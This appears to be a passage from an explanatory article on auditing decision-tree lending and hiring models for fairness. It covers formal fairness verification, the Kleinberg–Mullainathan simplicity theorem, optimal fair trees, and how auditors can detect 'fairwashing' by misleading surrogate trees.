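The comparison with marketing is weak because people aren't assigned to racial groups at random. When a company chooses at random who receives a promotion, a difference in sales is good evidence that the promotion worked. A gap between racial groups inside a leaf may instead come from a difference that the data don't record. The largest gaps may also be partly due to chance, so the auditor should check them using data from new people.

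### Proving that an attribute cannot change a decision

Formal verification can prove that no change to a sensitive attribute would alter certain decisions, including decisions about people who are not in any dataset.

*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) checks fairness for one person at a time. It defines who counts as similar to that person, for example anyone with the same features except sex. Its verifier, Silva, represents all those similar people as a box of possible feature values, finds every leaf that someone in the box could reach, and checks whether those leaves give the same answer. If they do, the model is fair to that person in this sense.

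A data table often replaces a category such as colour with one yes-or-no column per value. A plain box would then include impossible people, marked as neither white nor black or as both, who can make a fair forest look unfair. Ranzato and colleagues therefore require exactly one of those columns to be "yes".

They also used the verifier to train trees. Their method, FATT, evolves a population of trees by combining and altering them at random and favouring those that are accurate and verifiably fair. The table compares a single FATT tree with an ordinary random forest. "Verified" is the share of test cases for which changing the sensitive attribute provably can't change the prediction.

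| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, forest → FATT | Verified, forest → FATT | Leaves, forest → FATT | Checking time per case, forest → FATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 82.8% → 80.8% | 91.7% → 100% | 1,427 → 43 | 0.03 → 0.02 ms |
| COMPAS, race | 66.6% → 64.1% | 48.0% → 100% | 147,219 → 75 | 0.36 → 0.07 ms |
| Crime in US communities, state | 81.0% → 79.5% | 86.2% → 100% | 14,148 → 11 | 0.12 → 0.07 ms |
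| German Credit, sex | 76.5% → 72.0% | 91.5% → 100% | 5,743 → 2 | 0.06 → 0.03 ms |
| Health insurance, sex and age group | 85.3% → 77.9% | 7.8% → 99.99% | 2,558,676 → 84 | 1.40 → 0.06 ms |

Checks that also allow small changes in numerical features, such as a difference of about four years in age on the Adult dataset, can take longer. On the crime data, they took about two seconds per community for the forest but still 0.07 milliseconds for the FATT tree.

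A model can score 100% on this fairness measure by giving everyone the same answer. The FATT tree for German Credit is a stump with 72% accuracy, barely better than labeling every applicant a good risk, which would be correct for 71% of the test set. The home-ownership tree would also be verified as fair for every applicant, despite its 60-point approval gap.

Ranzato and colleagues' guarantee covers the people in a test set and everyone similar to them. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* extends the analysis to every possible input. Its algorithm takes the boxes of inputs where changing the sensitive attribute might change the prediction and builds short rules that avoid all of them. It starts with one-condition rules, keeps those that avoid every box, and combines the others into longer rules.

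One of the resulting rules for German Credit covers people with no checking account, savings known to the bank, and no other instalment plans. For these people, switching the recorded sex can't change the predicted credit risk. Every rule is proven to hold, even if the user stops the algorithm early. If the algorithm runs to the end, the rules cover everything outside the boxes, although the boxes may be larger than necessary.

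The tests used random forests with up to 13 trees of depth six, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For the largest forests and rules of up to six conditions, the rule-building step took about 30 minutes on Adult, five minutes on German Credit and 13 seconds on the health data. Time grows exponentially with model size, so this method is probably too slow for boosted models with hundreds of trees.

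In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on which cases were counted. In the largest Adult forest, sex might change the prediction for at most 0.6% of the people in the test set, but for up to 23.5% of randomly generated combinations of features. For the health data, the figures were 2.0% and 25.9%. A regulator interested in actual harm would care more about the test-set figures, while the figures for random combinations matter to a lender that plans to use the model on a new population.

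### Whether simple trees are less fair

Auditors want shallow trees because people can read them. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that this preference can reduce fairness as well as accuracy.

They consider an employer, college or lender that ranks applicants by a score and accepts a fixed share from the top. Each applicant has a true value, such as future productivity. Efficiency is the average value of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The proof needs four assumptions:

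- Among people with the same features, group membership has no effect on value.
- The higher the value, the larger the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
- No two different sets of people have exactly the same average value by coincidence.

A model is simple if it sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, scores each cell by the average value of its members, and has at least one cell whose members differ in value. The leaves of a decision tree are cells of this kind.

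Under these assumptions, every simple model has a more complex alternative that is at least as good on both efficiency and equity at every acceptance rate, and better on both at one or more rates.

Take 200 job applicants, with 100 in advantaged group A and 100 in disadvantaged group B. Only people with both a degree and experience are of much value to the employer:

| | Group A | Group B | Value |
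|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and experience | 72 | 2 | 1 |
| Degree only | 18 | 8 | Just above 0 |
| Experience only | 8 | 18 | Slightly lower |
| Neither | 2 | 72 | 0 |

A stump that splits on the degree puts 90 people from group A and 10 from group B in its better leaf, with an average value of about 0.74. If the employer hires a few people at random from that leaf, 10% of them will come from group B on average. A second model could give the two people from group B who have both qualifications their own leaf, ranked first, so that the first two hires are from group B and have the highest value. Until the employer has hired all 100 people with degrees, the second model gives a higher value and a larger share of hires from group B, on average. After that, both models lead to the same hires. The general proof shows that a simple model always allows a change like this, either promoting strong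 candidates from the disadvantaged group or demoting weak ones from the advantaged group.

The improved model uses group membership to rank two people from group B ahead of 72 equally qualified people from group A, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this in their analysis to show what would be lost by banning it, and they note that decision-makers often legally consider disadvantages such as geography.

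A more accurate tree is not necessarily fairer. If the employer could rank everyone by true value and hired 74 people, only two (2.7%) would come from group B, compared with 10% under the stump. The theorem guarantees that some better model exists, but not that a tree of depth six is better than a tree of depth three. It applies to both trees if their leaves mix people of different values.

A second theorem concerns models that ignore group membership. In the example, 80% of the people from group A in the better leaf have both qualifications, compared with 20% of those from group B. An employer who cares only about efficiency can therefore gain by splitting that leaf on group and hiring from group A first. Leaving out experience creates this incentive to discriminate, because group membership would add nothing to a model that included both features.

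This gives an auditor another possible explanation for a split on race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case with three relevant features, where an applicant is qualified if at least two are present. Suppose each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group B. In the better leaf of a stump on group, 97% of people are qualified, compared with 91% for a stump on any one feature. The tree would therefore split on group at its root, even though group has no effect on anyone's qualifications and a deep enough tree could do without it. When a shallow tree splits on a sensitive attribute, the auditor can ask the lender to refit it with more depth or more features and see whether that split still has any gain.

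Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this result with a field experiment on policies that stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks widened after the policies took effect, possibly because employers without the information relied more on race.

The assumptions are strong. If the recorded outcomes are biased, or the data lacks an important feature, group membership will predict the outcome even when the model uses every column. The second assumption has to hold at every level of value, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where group B is worse off on average but the first theorem fails. The theorem also guarantees no minimum improvement, and in the example the improvement involves two people out of 200. It doesn't cover boosted models in general, because a sum of stumps may not give each cell its average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave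 the similar case of linear models open.

### What optimal fair trees achieve

Experiments can test whether simple trees perform much worse in practice. Greedily built trees are poorly suited to this test because a bad result might come from the greedy search rather than the tree's size. Several researchers have therefore searched for the most accurate tree of a given size whose gap between groups stays below a chosen limit.

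The search is difficult because one part of the tree can cancel a gap that another part creates, as the leaf for tenants did in the loan example. A program that optimises only for accuracy can solve the left and right sides separately, but one that also limits the gap can't immediately discard a branch that contributes +60 points. If the other branch contains 20% of group A and 80% of group B, it could contribute anything from −80 to +20 points, so the total might still be zero.

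Van der Linden and colleagues calculate such ranges during the search and discard a partial tree only when no completion of it would be worth keeping. Their method is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact methods, which often needed hours even for small datasets. It can also list every tree that is a best compromise between accuracy and parity. An auditor could use that list to check a lender's claim that no small tree with a narrower gap would be accurate enough.

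In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) compared optimal trees with more complex models at the same permitted level of disparity. The best complex models were about 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new data, a gap Jo and colleagues call the "price of interpretability". However, the optimal trees consistently reached almost full parity, which the other methods rarely did.

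To compare different kinds of model, they count the minimum number of parameters needed to make a prediction. A full tree of depth three has 15 (seven splits and eight leaves), and a forest of 100 such trees has 1,500. The earlier neural network with 14 inputs and two layers of 20 units has 700 connections. The count is crude, since predicting for one person takes only three of the small tree's seven splits, but it puts the models on one scale.

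These findings are compatible with the theorem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare a simple model with the best model that could exist if everyone's true value were known. Jo and colleagues compare it with models that real algorithms learned from limited data, and those algorithms may not find the fairer complex model. The measured loss in accuracy is large enough to matter to a lender, but an optimal small tree looks like a reasonable choice when the lender's priority is near-equal approval rates.

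Small trees can even have an advantage under a different definition of fairness, which requires similar people to get the same prediction. Ranzato and colleagues trained ordinary trees with the depth and minimum leaf size that FATT had found. Averaged over their five datasets, the trees shrank from 572 leaves to 43, and accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.8%. The share of cases that got the same prediction as all similar cases rose from 52% to 70%. A tree with fewer thresholds has fewer places where a small difference between two people can change the prediction. This definition does not take approval rates into account, so an auditor who hears that simpler trees are fairer, or less fair, should ask which measure is meant.

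### Surrogate trees that hide a gap

All of this assumes that the auditor is inspecting the actual model. A company may instead keep its model secret and offer a surrogate tree as an explanation, along with the tree's fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the model.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still hide a large gap in approval rates. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants, and the secret model approves 70% of the majority and 20% of the minority. A surrogate that copied every decision, except that it approved another 50% of the minority, would show equal approval rates. It would disagree with the model on only 5% of applicants, so the company could truthfully advertise 95% fidelity. If the two groups were the same size, a surrogate with the same fidelity could reduce the apparent gap by at most 10 percentage points. A small tree usually can't select exactly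 the applicants whose decisions must change, but a company can search through many trees for one that comes close.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that such a search works. They coined the term fairwashing for making an unfair model look fair through a misleading explanation. Their program, LaundryML, searches many rule lists, which are trees with a single long branch, for ones that match the secret model closely while showing a smaller gap. In experiments on Adult and COMPAS, it found rule lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the models they supposedly explained. It could also produce misleading explanations of individual decisions.

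*Characterizing the Risk of Fairwashing* (2021), by members of the same team, found that these explanations can still fit the model's decisions about people whose data wasn't used to build them. An explanation built for one secret model could also work for another. An auditor therefore can't rely on new cases to expose the deception.

In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that compares the surrogate's fidelity between groups (100% for the majority and 50% for the minority in the example above). They found much larger differences in surrogates built to deceive than in honest ones, and the test still worked when the deceiver knew about it and tried to evade it.

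The auditor should also look at the direction of the disagreements. If the surrogate wrongly refuses 10% of one group and wrongly approves 10% of the other, its fidelity is 90% for both, but it can understate the gap in approval rates by 20 points. Anyone who can run the secret model to calculate fidelity can also count its approvals by group, which measures the disparity without a surrogate.

This trick is impossible when the printed trees are the deployed model, because there is no second model for the explanation to misrepresent. The company could still conceal unfairness by printing an old version of the trees, leaving out a rule that staff apply afterwards, or setting a different approval threshold for each branch office. It could also choose, from many equally accurate trees, one that masks its proxies or spreads them over several innocent-looking splits.

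The auditor can detect a false printout by running the printed trees on past applications and comparing the results with the actual decisions. If the two differ in 2% of cases, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. The auditor should sample each group separately, since a small group could otherwise contribute too few cases. If the company says the printed trees are the whole system, a single mismatch requires an explanation. A surrogate's owner can explain away a few errors, because a surrogate is expected to disagree with the model sometimes.
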